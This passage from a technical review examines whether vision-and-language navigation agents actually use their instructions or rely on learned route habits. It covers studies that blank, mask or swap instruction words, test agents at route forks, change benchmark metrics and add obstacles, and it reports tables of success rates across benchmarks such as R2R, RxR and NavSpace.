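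Removing the instruction only at test time examines the trained agent itself, but the resulting drop in SR can overstate the agent's reliance on language because it never trained with blank instructions. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes with instructions and 20% with blank ones, while a second agent trained without instructions succeeds in 40%. Blanking the text lowers the first agent's SR by 40 points, but 40% is achievable without instructions, so only 20 of those points required one. The other 20 may only reflect the unfamiliar input. An instruction from another route would look normal, but it would send an agent that follows it to the wrong place, and SR could then fall below what habits alone achieve.

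Researchers can also mask or swap selected words, such as nouns or "left" and "right", to find out which ones matter. However, success rate magnifies small effects because errors compound over an episode. If a change lowers the accuracy of each decision from 95% to 90%, the success rate of an agent that must get six decisions right falls from 74% to 53%.

Researchers can also guide the agent along a recorded route to a chosen point, add a command such as "turn left" and observe its next action. Because the agent's position and history stay the same, any change in the action comes from the added words. This test measures a local response and does not show whether the agent could complete a whole route.

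### Agents trained without instructions

In 2018, Thomason and colleagues trained versions of the original R2R agent without instructions, without images or without either. Every version still received its previous action and could tell which moves were available. They trained each version once with behavioural cloning and once with student forcing. These are the success rates in unseen buildings:

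| Input | Behavioural cloning | Student forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instructions | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Instructions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

The instruction gain was 3.0 points with behavioural cloning and 8.5 points with student forcing. Both used the same network and human-written data, so the difference came from the training procedure. Thomason and colleagues suggest that student forcing lets the agent see more of each building and gives it more practice at connecting words with images.

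The behavioural-cloning agent that couldn't see did better than the one with both inputs. A command such as "walk forward and turn right" is useful even without images, and in new buildings the images may have distracted the other agent more than they helped it. The agent with neither input did slightly better than an untrained agent that walks roughly straight ahead, which scored 16.3%. The agent without inputs could learn simple rules from the order of actions, such as stopping after the usual number of steps and not turning left immediately after turning right.

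*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) introduced R2R-CE, the version of R2R without a navigation graph, and repeated the test on it. In unseen buildings, a model trained without instructions reached 17% SR, and the same model trained with them reached 20%. Their paths were about equally close to the described ones, with nDTW of 0.42 and 0.43. In seen buildings, the SR was 18% without instructions and 25% with them.

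On R2R-CE, removing the instruction lowered the model's success rate (SR) to 17%. An agent that picks a random heading and walks the average distance succeeds in only 3% of episodes, because it gets stuck on furniture and walls, so the 17% came from learned habits. These habits depended on depth images, without which SR fell to 4%. Removing the colour images instead also lowered SR to 17%, so the model evidently made little use of either the words or the appearance of the objects they name.

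The small gain may say more about the model than about the benchmark. Krantz and colleagues' best agent, which could attend to different parts of the instruction as it moved, reached 32% in unseen buildings. They did not train a version of it without instructions. If habits could take it no further than 17%, its instruction gain would be 15 points, but a better network may also learn better habits. (Robot arms can show an equally small difference. In 2026, Lian and colleagues found success rates of 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them on 24 tabletop tasks.)

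### Masking words in nine agents

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) masked words in the instructions at test time, without changing the agents' training. They masked either all nouns, as a stand-in for object words, or six direction words: left, right, back, front, forward and stop. They also masked the same number of random words, to separate the effect of losing these particular words from the effect of losing any words.

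The table shows how much the SR of indoor navigation agents changes from their score with the full instruction. The EnvDrop agent comes from the same project as the EnvDrop instruction generator, and the PREVALENT agent comes from the same project as the PREVALENT dataset.

| Agent | Benchmark | Full SR | Objects masked | Random control | Directions masked | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
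| EnvDrop | R2R | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| FAST | R2R | 63.9% | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | R2R | 53.3% | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT | R2R | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | 40.2% | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| HAMT | RxR | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |

Masking object or direction words hurt all six agents more than masking random words did, so the agents used both kinds. But a drop can be misleading without a control. EnvDrop lost 36% of its successes when object words were masked, and 31% when the same number of random words were. The controls are also imperfect. In the paper's example, the random words masked as a control for object words include "left" and "stop".

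Agents also did surprisingly well on R2R without directions. PREVALENT kept 89% of its successes, leaving an SR of about 51%. The two agents on RxR lost much more. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to R2R's shortest-path rule, which makes guessing easier. But RxR's instructions are also almost four times as long and its routes have more steps, so agents have more chances to make a mistake.

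The pattern was different outdoors. On Touchdown, a benchmark set in Google Street View, an agent called ARC lost 90% of its successes when direction words were masked, compared with 23% when random words were masked instead. It lost 36% when object words were masked, less than the 55% in that test's random control. The agent therefore depended heavily on the instruction but made little use of the landmarks in it.

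Another test kept the instruction unchanged and hid the objects it mentions from the images. If an agent looks for the piano when the instruction says "piano", hiding the piano should reduce its success about as much as masking the word. Recurrent VLN-BERT lost only 5% of its successes when the mentioned objects were hidden, compared with 3% when random objects were hidden and 21% when the object words were masked. Zhu and colleagues therefore doubt that these agents reliably match words to objects. A word such as "stove" may still help an agent that never finds the stove, because it suggests that the route goes to a kitchen. The agent would then be combining the instruction with its exploration prior.

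### Swapping left and right

In 2023, Hahn and colleagues masked or swapped words in R2R instructions and tested three agents on them in the dataset's unseen buildings. VLN-BERT and AirBert choose among whole paths, while Recurrent VLN-BERT chooses one step at a time.

| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns masked | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
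| Verbs masked | 55.8% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |
| All words masked | 30.2% | – | – |

Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the instructions gave VLN-BERT only four more successes in 2,349 episodes. Masking all the words lowered its success rate by 25.7 points, so the model depends heavily on the instruction, but it uses almost only the nouns.

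The difference between the agents comes mainly from how they choose. For a path-ranking model, a search procedure proposes up to 30 complete paths from the starting point. The model receives all the views along each path and scores how well they match the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "Turn left, pass the piano and stop in the kitchen." If only one of the proposed paths passes a piano and ends in a kitchen, the model can pick it from the nouns alone. The correct turn is already part of that path, so replacing "left" with "right" doesn't change the model's choice.

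A step-by-step agent doesn't have the views from further along the route. At the first junction, the piano and the kitchen may both be out of sight, and "left" may be the only useful word in the sentence. Recurrent VLN-BERT lost 8 points when "left" and "right" were missing and 16 when they were swapped. The larger loss suggests that it followed the wrong directions in some episodes, since lacking the correct directions should by itself lower the score about equally in both cases.

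The agent still succeeded in 46.7% of episodes with every "left" and "right" swapped, but it didn't necessarily guess in all of them. Some instructions contain neither word, and others use the words to describe where an object is rather than where to go. An agent can also reasonably ignore a command to turn left if the only door is on the right.

Path ranking requires a lot of extra travel that SR doesn't measure. To compare the views along 30 paths, a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to explore those paths first. With that distance included, both path-ranking models have an SPL of 0.01 on the test set, compared with 0.57 for Recurrent VLN-BERT. Their insensitivity to direction words is not necessarily typical of agents that have to decide as they go.

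The 30.2% scored without language may also overstate performance with no instruction. Path-ranking systems usually choose from a list of paths generated by another agent that was given the instruction. If this system does too, even a random choice from the list benefits from the instruction.

AirBert extends VLN-BERT by adding a training objective and training on images and text from Airbnb listings. It reached an SR 10.6 points higher than VLN-BERT's, but swapping left and right still lowered its SR by only 0.4 points. The extra training helped the model match words to places without making it use directions. Hahn and colleagues think the lack of variety in the 61 training buildings is a leading cause of the reliance on nouns. But Recurrent VLN-BERT was trained in the same buildings and did use directions, so the lack of variety can't be the whole explanation.

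### One added command

The masking results came from whole episodes, in which one early mistake can ruin the rest of the route. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, therefore tested single decisions. They cut RxR routes at an intermediate viewpoint and kept only the part of the instruction that leads there. They moved the agent along this partial route, then compared the probabilities it gave to each possible action with and without an added command. They used only viewpoints that offered both right and wrong moves.

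The main agent tested was HAMT, a step-by-step agent that was close to the best available at the time. Its average probability of stopping was 72% when the sentence "This is your destination" was added, and 65% with no added command, because it treated the end of the text as a signal to stop. This is a reason to distrust tests with blank instructions. An agent that stops when the text runs out may stop immediately when there is no text, and would then fail however good its habits are.

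HAMT responded strongly to commands to turn. "Turn left and walk forward" raised the probability of moving to a viewpoint on the left by 38 percentage points, and the equivalent command for the right raised the probability of moving right by 44. The "forward" command raised the probability of moving forward by only 16 points, partly because the agent already tended to go forward when it moved. About a third of the moves in RxR's training routes are within 15 degrees of straight ahead, and the agent kept some of this forward bias even when told to turn.

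The response to objects was much weaker. Adding "Walk towards the" and the name of a visible object within 3 metres raised the probability of moving in its direction by 7 points. The added text also lowered the probability of stopping from 65% to 37%, so some of the increase may only be because the agent moved more often. A simple rule that favors going forward made errors of a similar size. When the text named a room instead of an object, HAMT's expected next position was about 0.26 metres closer to a room of that type if one was a single move away. When the room was several moves away, naming it had almost no effect on where the agent ended up.

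Yang and colleagues compared three agents by the average probability they gave to correct actions, listed here in order of their overall performance on RxR:

| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7% | 27.1% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| EnvDrop with CLIP images | 66.8% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 26.8% |
| HAMT | 71.7% | 43.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

The better agents were better at stopping, and HAMT was much better at turning. Scores for objects improved by less than two points. Three agents are weak evidence of a general trend, but the results fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that hiding an object matters much less than hiding its name. Yang and colleagues suspect that two of HAMT's additional training tasks helped it with turns. In one, it predicts the direction of its next move from the instruction, its history and the current view. In the other, it predicts the relative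 position of two views. HAMT's response to turns therefore doesn't show that imitation and reinforcement learning are enough by themselves.

### Two instructions at the same fork

*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, October 2026), the closest thing to a decisive test of recent models, evaluated four navigation VLAs at 3,252 points where two routes diverge. Both instructions at each point describe a route that exists, so a change in behaviour can be checked against the right answer.

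Sun and colleagues built each test from two routes in the same building that share a stretch and then separate, for example with one turning left and the other continuing up the stairs. Using existing annotations that link each part of an instruction to a part of its route, they cut both instructions at the fork. They kept the first part of one and attached either its own second part or the other's. They then replayed the recorded route up to the fork and gave the model each version, so the position and images were the same and only the description of what to do next differed.

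The first measure is how often a model produced the same next four actions under both instructions. At least one of the four correct actions always differs between the two, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would never do this.

The second measure can detect smaller changes. For each branch, it subtracts the average log-probability of the correct actions under the other instruction from their average under the matching one, then takes the exponential of the difference to give a ratio. A ratio of 1 means the instruction made no difference on average, and a ratio of 2 means the matching instruction made each correct action about twice as probable. The last column gives the share of forks at which both branches became more probable under their own instruction. If the two results were independent coin tosses, this share would be 25%.

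| Model | SR on RxR-CE | Same four actions | Probability ratio | Both branches favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 1.01 | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 2.31 | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 1.44 | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 1.55 | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate on RxR-CE, the continuous version of RxR, but changing the instruction at a fork hardly affected its behavior. The other three models clearly responded to the change. StreamVLN and FutureNav have almost identical success rates, but StreamVLN's preference for the instructed branch was considerably stronger. Success rates of this kind therefore don't show how closely a model follows its instructions.

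The Uni-NaVid result is puzzling, because 56% would be a very high score on RxR's long routes for an agent that ignored the text. The test covers only four actions, which is at most 1 metre of walking or 60 degrees of turning with R2R-CE's usual steps, so it could miss a slow response after a fork. Replaying a recorded route might also put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. Training a version without instructions would help distinguish these explanations from a strong exploration prior.

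StreamVLN's results show when a model is more likely to rely on something other than the instruction. It repeated the same actions in 37% of cases when the choice was between going forward and turning left, compared with 27% when the choice was between left and right. It also repeated its actions more often when more of the instruction was already complete, in 36% of cases with at least 77 tokens (words or parts of words) before the fork, compared with 31% for the shortest beginnings. The model may have more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a longer text.

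Sun and colleagues also changed the route by which the model reached the fork, along with the matching first half of the instruction, but kept the second half the same. The correct next actions did not change, but StreamVLN produced the same actions in only 51% of cases, FutureNav in 28% and JanusVLN in 25%. The earlier route thus had a large effect on what these models did next.

One reason could be that the models remember particular training routes. Of the 3,252 forks, 2,367 come from training routes and only 385 from unseen validation routes. StreamVLN predicted the correct actions better with the original instruction than with a recombined one, and the difference was more than twice as large on training routes as on unseen ones. A clumsy join between the two halves could make recombined instructions harder, but it wouldn't explain why the difference is larger on training routes. The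 overall figures may therefore underestimate how well the models follow instructions in new buildings.

### Reversing the first turn

In *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced LAW2, a test set that includes a simpler version of this experiment. They selected 82 episodes from R2R-CE's unseen buildings in which the instruction begins with an explicit turn and the opposite turn is also physically possible. They reversed the direction word and left the rest of the instruction unchanged.

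With the original text, a trained model called AwareVLN turned the instructed way in 91.5% of episodes. With the direction word reversed, it turned the newly instructed way in 43.9% and the original way in 54.9%, so it must have made the same turn under both instructions in at least 46% of episodes. It reached the original goal in 64.6% of episodes with the original text and 46.3% with the reversed word.

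The unchanged text complicates this result, which looks like strong evidence of a habit. If the instruction is "turn right and go past the sofa" but the sofa is on the left, an agent that understands the whole sentence has to choose between the direction and the landmark, and going left would be reasonable. Sun and colleagues avoid this conflict by changing the whole description of the next branch.

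Peng and colleagues' own system uses pretrained vision-language models without any navigation training. It followed the reversed word in 70.7% of episodes, more often than AwareVLN did, although it reached far fewer goals on R2R-CE overall (26.3% against about 65%). Training on navigation routes may weaken obedience to instructions, but system design matters too. CA-Nav also has no navigation training, yet it followed the reversed word in only 26.8% of episodes. Peng and colleagues' system explicitly splits the instruction into steps and works through them in order.

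A second LAW2 test kept only the last annotated part of the instruction, in 174 episodes. The R2R example with the stairs and the piano would become something like "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." Without the earlier directions, AwareVLN's SR fell 27 points, from 62.4% to 35.3%, and its nDTW fell from 0.65 to 0.48. The model therefore still succeeded in 35.3% of episodes without a description of the route, but this is not a no-instruction score, since the last sentence often identifies the goal.

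The third test used 200 instructions, each paraphrased in four styles. Three of the styles raised AwareVLN's SR by only 2 to 4 points. The fourth replaced landmark names with other descriptions of the same things, and SR fell from 59% to 50%. That is 18 fewer successes, so chance could account for part of the drop. If the effect is real, the model depends on the landmarks but recognises them better under familiar names.

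Paraphrase tests can't measure reliance on the instruction by themselves. The intended route stays the same, so an agent that ignored language completely would pass every one of them. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested Uni-NaVid and two other agents with rewritten instructions and with masks over non-essential words. These changes also keep the intended route the same, so a stable score could come from good language understanding or from none.

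### No direct test of ScaleVLN or SRDF

The ScaleVLN and SRDF agents are the clearest examples of training on millions of synthetic instructions. A search found no published test of either agent with empty, shuffled or mismatched instructions, and no version of either trained without text. The 2026 tests cover large, recent models, but those models differ in design as well as training data. Neither NavBind nor LAW2 varies the amount of training data within one model, so their results can't show whether more data makes an agent more or less dependent on its instruction.

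Wang and colleagues report oracle success, the share of episodes in which the agent passes close enough to the goal, whether or not it stops there. Comparing this with how often it does stop there gives a small clue about how the agent uses the instruction to decide where to stop, which usually depends on the last sentence. On R2R's test set, their agent without ScaleVLN passed close enough to the goal in 76% of episodes and stopped there in 69%. The best version with ScaleVLN and a larger image encoder raised these figures to 86% and 80%. The gap hardly changed, from 7 points to 6, so nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the goal area more often, which could reflect better route-following or better guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that stopping needs more work, since the remaining gap is about as large as the one between their agent and human performance.

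Scores from older agents don't show how much agents trained on large synthetic datasets rely on instructions. Krantz and colleagues' 17% without instructions came from a small recurrent network trained on a few thousand routes. The same experiment with ScaleVLN's 4.9 million routes might produce a much higher score, because the agent would learn more about how buildings are laid out. HAMT's strong response to turns also can't be assumed in a different agent trained on different data, which may have learned to use other parts of the text. Measuring the effect of scale would require training the same agent on small and large datasets, with and without instructions, and testing each version at forks in new buildings.

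## Benchmarks in which guessing the route fails

Changing the instruction at a fork tests one decision. To test whole episodes, researchers can choose routes and goals so that an agent relying on habit ends up in the wrong place or reaches the right place by the wrong route. A high score on such a benchmark is better evidence that the agent used the instruction.

### Routes that double back

The Room-for-Room (R4R) dataset joins R2R routes end to end, with a connecting stretch where necessary, and joins their instructions in the same order. It has 233,613 training instructions and another 45,162 for 11 unseen buildings. Zhou and colleagues note that a joined route need not be the shortest path to its goal, so an agent can no longer work out the route from the goal alone.

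For example, suppose a 12-metre corridor has a viewpoint every 2 metres. The instruction sends the agent to the far end and then back to a bathroom door 4 metres from the start. An agent that guesses that the bathroom is the goal and goes straight there succeeds with an SPL of 1. But the 11 points of the described path are a total of 32 metres from the agent's path, so its nDTW is exp(−32/33), or about 0.38. An agent that follows the instruction exactly walks 20 metres and has an nDTW of 1, but its SPL is 0.20.

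SPL therefore gives the wrong agent a higher score on such routes. To measure how well an agent's path matches the described one on R4R, *LOViS* (2022) uses nDTW, sDTW and a score for how much of the described path the agent covers. The same problem arises on RxR, and *PRET* (2024) calls SPL unsuitable for that dataset. RxR's English instructions average 102 words, compared with 52 on R4R and 26 on R2R.

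Assumptions about routes still help agents on these benchmarks. Each half of an R4R route is a shortest path, so an agent can often guess the next move even if it can't guess the whole route. Zhou and colleagues dropped the shortest-path assumption for R4R but kept a more general prior about routes, and their agent matched the described paths better than earlier agents did.

### More successes, but no closer to the path

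SRDF, the data loop in which a navigator and an instruction generator filter each other's output, produced a large improvement on R4R. Wang and colleagues compare it with earlier agents, including HAMT, VER and BSG, in unseen buildings. The last column divides sDTW by SR, which gives the average path match on successful episodes:

| Agent | SR | sDTW | sDTW ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 44.6% | 31.8 | 0.71 |
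| VER | 47.0% | 33.0 | 0.70 |
| BSG | 47.0% | 34.0 | 0.72 |
| SRDF | 64.4% | 44.6 | 0.69 |

SRDF succeeds in many more episodes than BSG, but its successful paths don't match the description better, with an average match of 0.69 compared with 0.72. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement in success to well-aligned data, which they say helps the agent follow instructions step by step even on very long routes. If the agent followed the steps more closely, the average match should have risen too.

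SRDF's successes probably include harder episodes that BSG fails, which would lower its average match. Suppose SRDF also scores 34.0 points of sDTW on the 47% of episodes where BSG succeeds. Its remaining successes, 17.4% of all episodes, would then have an average match of (44.6 − 34.0) / 17.4, or about 0.61. The agent may have followed difficult routes loosely, or followed some closely and taken shortcuts on others. SRDF also has a much larger image encoder than most earlier agents, so better vision may explain part of its higher SR.

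The RxR results are more favorable. In unseen buildings with English instructions, SRDF reached 78.8% SR and an nDTW of 74.4, compared with 64.7% and 70.4 for MARVAL, the agent trained on millions of Marky instructions. This nDTW includes failed episodes, so dividing it by SR would be meaningless, and some of the increase may come from failing less often. But a higher SR doesn't guarantee a higher nDTW, since another agent, MAGIC-L, had an SR of 72.9% but an nDTW of only 68.1, lower than MARVAL's. SRDF's improvement on both is therefore reasonable evidence that it followed the routes more closely. Its fine-tuning for RxR also included Marky's English instructions, so the improvement doesn't come from SRDF's own data alone.

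The comparison has no random baseline on either benchmark. It also has no text-free version of SRDF, so it can't show how much of these scores an agent could achieve by guessing the route without instructions.

### How DUET searches and turns back

An agent's path can also differ from the described one because the agent is searching. The navigator in both ScaleVLN and SRDF is DUET, which Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2022), in *Think Global, Act Local*, designed to explore buildings and correct its earlier decisions. It works as follows:

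1. At each viewpoint, DUET adds the viewpoint and its neighbours to a map. For places it has visited, the map stores a summary of the whole panorama. For places it has only seen from elsewhere, it stores an average of those partial views.
2. One part of the network compares the map with the instruction and scores every unvisited place on it, as well as the option to stop.
3. Another part examines the current panorama in detail and scores only the neighbouring viewpoints and stopping. It adds up its scores for neighbours already visited to get a single score for turning back, which it gives to all the places farther away.
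4. A learned weight between 0 and 1 combines the two sets of scores. DUET chooses the place with the highest total, and a program finds the shortest way there across the map.

If DUET opens a door and finds a bedroom, it can choose in a single decision to return to a door it passed three moves earlier. HAMT can choose only among neighbouring viewpoints, so it would need three consecutive decisions to get back there.

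This matters most when the instruction names only a goal, as in "Go into the living room and water the plant on the table." Nothing in that sentence says which door to take, so even an agent that understands every word may have to try several. A step-by-step instruction says which door to take, and the agent needs to turn back mainly after a mistake. The results in unseen buildings show this difference:

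| Benchmark | Instruction | HAMT, SR | DUET, SR | HAMT, SPL | DUET, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVERIE | Goal only | 33.0% | 47.0% | 30.2% | 33.7% |
| R2R | Step by step | 66% | 72% | 61% | 60% |

DUET's SR is 14 points higher than HAMT's on REVERIE and 6 points higher on R2R. Its searches are long, so its ratio of SPL to SR on REVERIE is 0.72, compared with 0.92 for HAMT. People also search, and they reached 81.5% SR and 53.7% SPL on REVERIE's test set, a ratio of 0.66.

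Chen and colleagues also tested the two parts of the network separately on REVERIE. With only the detailed view, the agent passed close to the goal in 31.0% of episodes and stopped there in 28.9%. With only the map, it passed close in 46.4% but stopped there in 36.5%. With both, the figures were 51.1% and 47.0%. The map therefore helped the agent get to more places, while the detailed view helped it recognise the goal.

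Exploring in this way makes SR a weaker test of route-following, since an agent that misreads "turn left" can go back and try the other exit. The agent still has to use the instruction, though, to recognise the goal when it gets there.

Training on synthetic route instructions also improved this kind of search. SRDF's version of DUET reached 60.4% SR on REVERIE, almost the same as the 61.0% of RREx-Bot, which explores the building beforehand. Its SPL was lower (45.4% compared with 58.8%) because it had to find the goal during the episode.

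### A suitcase in the hallway

In *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a step-by-step instruction becomes unusable partway. They blocked one, two or three links on each R2R route, choosing only links that the agent could get around. They used an image generator to add an obstacle, such as a suitcase, a sofa or a dog, to the views. While the agent is getting around an obstacle, the instruction gives it little guidance.

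They tested HAMT and DUET after training on R2R alone and after training on both normal and blocked routes. These are the success rates in unseen buildings:

| Agent and training | No block | 1 block | 2 blocks | 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT, R2R alone | 65% | 34% | 22% | 16% |
| DUET, R2R alone | 72% | 44% | 31% | 23% |
| HAMT, with blocked routes | 64% | 49% | 42% | 35% |
| DUET, with blocked routes | 65% | 65% | 63% | 60% |

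After training on R2R alone, DUET led by 7 to 10 points, and its lead was about the same with or without obstacles. Its lead with three obstacles grew to 25 points after it was also trained on blocked routes. Hong and colleagues credit the map, which makes sense, but the map evidently helped little with detours until DUET was trained on them.

The practice also made DUET search unnecessarily. On normal routes, its average path grew from 16.7 to 25.0 metres and its SR fell by 7 points. Hong and colleagues avoided the drop in SR by introducing blocked routes gradually and marking blocked places on the map. DUET then succeeded in 72% of normal episodes and 63% of those with three obstacles.

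They conclude that current agents rigidly follow instructions and can't adapt. The drop in success rate doesn't establish this, because the route described in R2R is also the shortest one, so an agent that ignored the text and guessed the usual route would encounter the same suitcase.

In the study, ScaleVLN's agent did best of the five agents that weren't trained on blocked routes, but it still lost nearly 20 points when one link was blocked. DUET without ScaleVLN's data lost 28. The additional data, perhaps with the help of a larger image encoder, therefore seems to have made the agent better at finding a way around. This improves exploration, but it doesn't show that the agent made more use of the instruction.

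### Counting doors and measuring metres

A benchmark can also make guessing fail by putting the necessary information in details that an agent can't infer from habit. For *NavSpace*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2025) asked people which kinds of instructions require spatial intelligence, and used 457 responses to choose six kinds. Annotators then steered an agent through HM3D buildings and wrote 1,228 instructions for the recorded routes, with GPT-5 suggesting drafts. If a different annotator couldn't reach the destination from the instruction alone, someone rewrote the instruction.

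The chance column below is for an agent that picks actions at random, with the same frequencies as in the benchmark's routes. StreamVLN is one of the VLAs from the fork experiment, and SNav is Yang, Long and colleagues' own model.

| What the instruction requires | Success radius | Chance | StreamVLN | SNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right floor | 3 m | 11.5% | 23.1% | 28.8% |
| Moving exact distances and angles | 1 m | 3.5% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
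| Taking an object's viewpoint | 2 m | 11.6% | 21.3% | 23.7% |
| Counting doors or relating objects | 2 m | 7.5% | 24.5% | 32.5% |
| Choosing by what is visible ("if … otherwise") | 2 m | 6.5% | 28.0% | 41.5% |
| Circling, returning, finding the farthest object | 1 m | 9.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | | 8.3% | 19.2% | 26.0% |

An agent that chose the four possible actions equally often averaged 4.2%. Both baselines are weak, and none of the 22 agents tested was trained without instructions.

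The last type of instruction also has a loophole, because NavSpace scores where the agent stops but not the path it takes. If the instruction says to walk to the sofa and come back, an agent that stops immediately is already at the goal. This may be why random actions succeed more than twice as often on these instructions as on those that give exact distances, even though both use the same 1-metre radius.

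NavSpace did not test the ScaleVLN or SRDF agents, but two of the VLAs it tested give a rough idea of the effect of scale. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamVLN as an advance on the earlier NaVid, with a stronger pretrained model and more training data, and lists success rates on R2R-CE of 56.9% for StreamVLN and 37.4% for NaVid. On NavSpace, where instructions depend on floors, distances and counting, StreamVLN averaged 19.2% and NaVid 20.0%, so StreamVLN's lead of almost 20 points disappeared.

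ETPNav, a much smaller agent, succeeds in 57% of R2R-CE episodes but only 4.3% on NavSpace, a lower rate than the better random agent's. Yang, Long and colleagues conclude from individual cases that small agents like ETPNav pick out the objects and actions an instruction mentions but miss how they relate. The earlier word-masking tests showed a similar reliance on nouns in some R2R agents.

NavSpace is better at exposing success that doesn't depend on the instruction than at explaining failure, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent ignored the text. GPT-5, which averaged 14.2%, sometimes answered questions about a distance or viewpoint correctly and then took actions that contradicted its answer. NaVid and StreamVLN did poorly when asked about distances, floors and layout along the correct route, and an agent that can't judge 5 metres will fail a 5-metre instruction even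 if it reads every word.

SNav was fine-tuned on instructions generated to require these skills. Leaving out any one of four kinds of instruction lowered its average from 26.0% to between 18.4% and 22.4%. Leaving out the "if … otherwise" data cut success on those instructions from 41.5% to 26.0%, more than any other omission did. But for exact distances, leaving out the matching data did no more harm than leaving out an unrelated kind.

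### A target that isn't there

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs REVERIE instructions with versions that ask for an object missing from the target room. A language model replaces the original target with another plausible object, so an instruction to water the plant in the lounge might become one to fetch a plate from it. An object detector then checks every panorama in the room, and the replacement is rejected if the detector finds that object. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The unseen validation set has 718 pairs, and both instructions in a pair share the same start and target room. The agent has to go to the room, look for the object and report whether it is there.

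The pairing sets chance accuracy at 50%. An agent that always gives the same answer, or that ignores the object's name, behaves the same way in both episodes of a pair and is right in only one.

Su and colleagues trained DUET on this task with an additional "not found" action. They compared it with agents built on general-purpose language models and with ROAM, their own system, which uses DUET to reach the room and a language model to search it. The third column here divides the second by the first:

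| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct, once there | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |

Once in the room, DUET was right 63% of the time, only moderately better than the 50% it would get by ignoring the object. Even this may overstate how well it checked, because people wrote the original instructions and a model rewrote them to make the false ones. Agents might learn to recognise the rewritten text, or objects that are unusual in a given room, without looking. An agent that reads the instruction but sees no images would test for this, but Su and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include one.

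Their main score, REV-SPL, is meant to prevent lucky answers. An episode counts only if the agent reaches the room and answers correctly, and it then scores

C · min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p)

where C is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, p is how far it walked in the room and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Suppose the reference search is 8 metres and the agent walks 4 metres, sees six of ten objects and answers correctly. It scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. An agent that answers correctly from the doorway scores zero. This explains how DUET can be right in a third of all episodes and have a REV-SPL of 4.2%. It also explains why ROAM scores lower with GPT-4o, which answered correctly more often but walked more than twice as far in the room.

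None of the agents in the comparison was trained on a dataset as large as ScaleVLN. More data of that kind would probably help an agent reach the right room, but every instruction in it describes a route that exists, so the agent would get no practice at recognizing wrong instructions.

### Which ability failed

Benchmarks like these show that agents fail, but not why they fail. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces failures to perception, memory, planning or action choice. The paper's program generates instructions for HM3D buildings and keeps altering them to find ones that make an agent fail. It then goes back through the episode and replaces one faulty output with a correct one, such as the right object labels or route. If the agent now succeeds, that error counts as a cause, and the program attributes the failure to the earliest such error.

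With three recent agents, correcting the blamed ability repaired 81% to 97% of the failures. Errors in choosing an action were easiest to repair, at about 95% or more, and memory errors were hardest, at 81% to 84%. The number of failures blamed on each ability is a poor measure of how common that kind of failure is, because the search is designed to balance failures among the four abilities.

The method also can't identify an agent that ignores its instruction, because understanding the instruction isn't one of the four abilities. Such an agent would plan a route to the wrong place, and the program could attribute the failure to planning. The correct plan comes from an expert that has the full map and knows the goal, so substituting it would let the agent succeed whether or not it had read the instruction.

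### When the instruction is at fault

Wang, Fang and colleagues propose instead that many failures occur because the instruction doesn't say enough. They distinguish between directional ambiguity, where several routes fit the text, and docking ambiguity, where several stopping places do. They sampled 100 successful and 100 failed StreamVLN episodes from R2R-CE's unseen buildings. For each episode, they gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the instruction and ten images from the correct route, and had each model label whether either ambiguity was present.

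On average, the models found directional ambiguity in 48.3% of the failed episodes and 22.7% of the successful ones. Docking ambiguity was also more common in failed episodes, by 17.7 percentage points.

Combined with StreamVLN's overall SR of 57%, these figures imply that it succeeds in roughly 38% of episodes with ambiguous directions and 66% of those with clear ones. If every instruction had clear directions and the agent did equally well on all of them, its SR would rise to about 66%, so ambiguous directions could explain around a fifth of its failures. The agent would still fail in about a third of episodes, although some of those instructions may be vague about where to stop.

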